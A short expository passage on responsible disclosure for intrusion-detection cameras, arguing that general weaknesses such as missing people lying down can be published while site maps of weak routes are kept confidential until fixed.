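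Separating general findings from site maps makes the disagreement easier to handle. Publishing the finding that detectors often miss people lying down helps intruders little, since professional intruders already crawl, and it gives every operator a reason to test for the problem. A map of one yard with its worst route marked helps an intruder far more than it helps other operators, so there is a good case for keeping it confidential until the gaps are closed. The public has a stronger claim to know how often a system makes mistakes when its cameras watch public places, and an operator can publish miss and false-alarm rates without the map.
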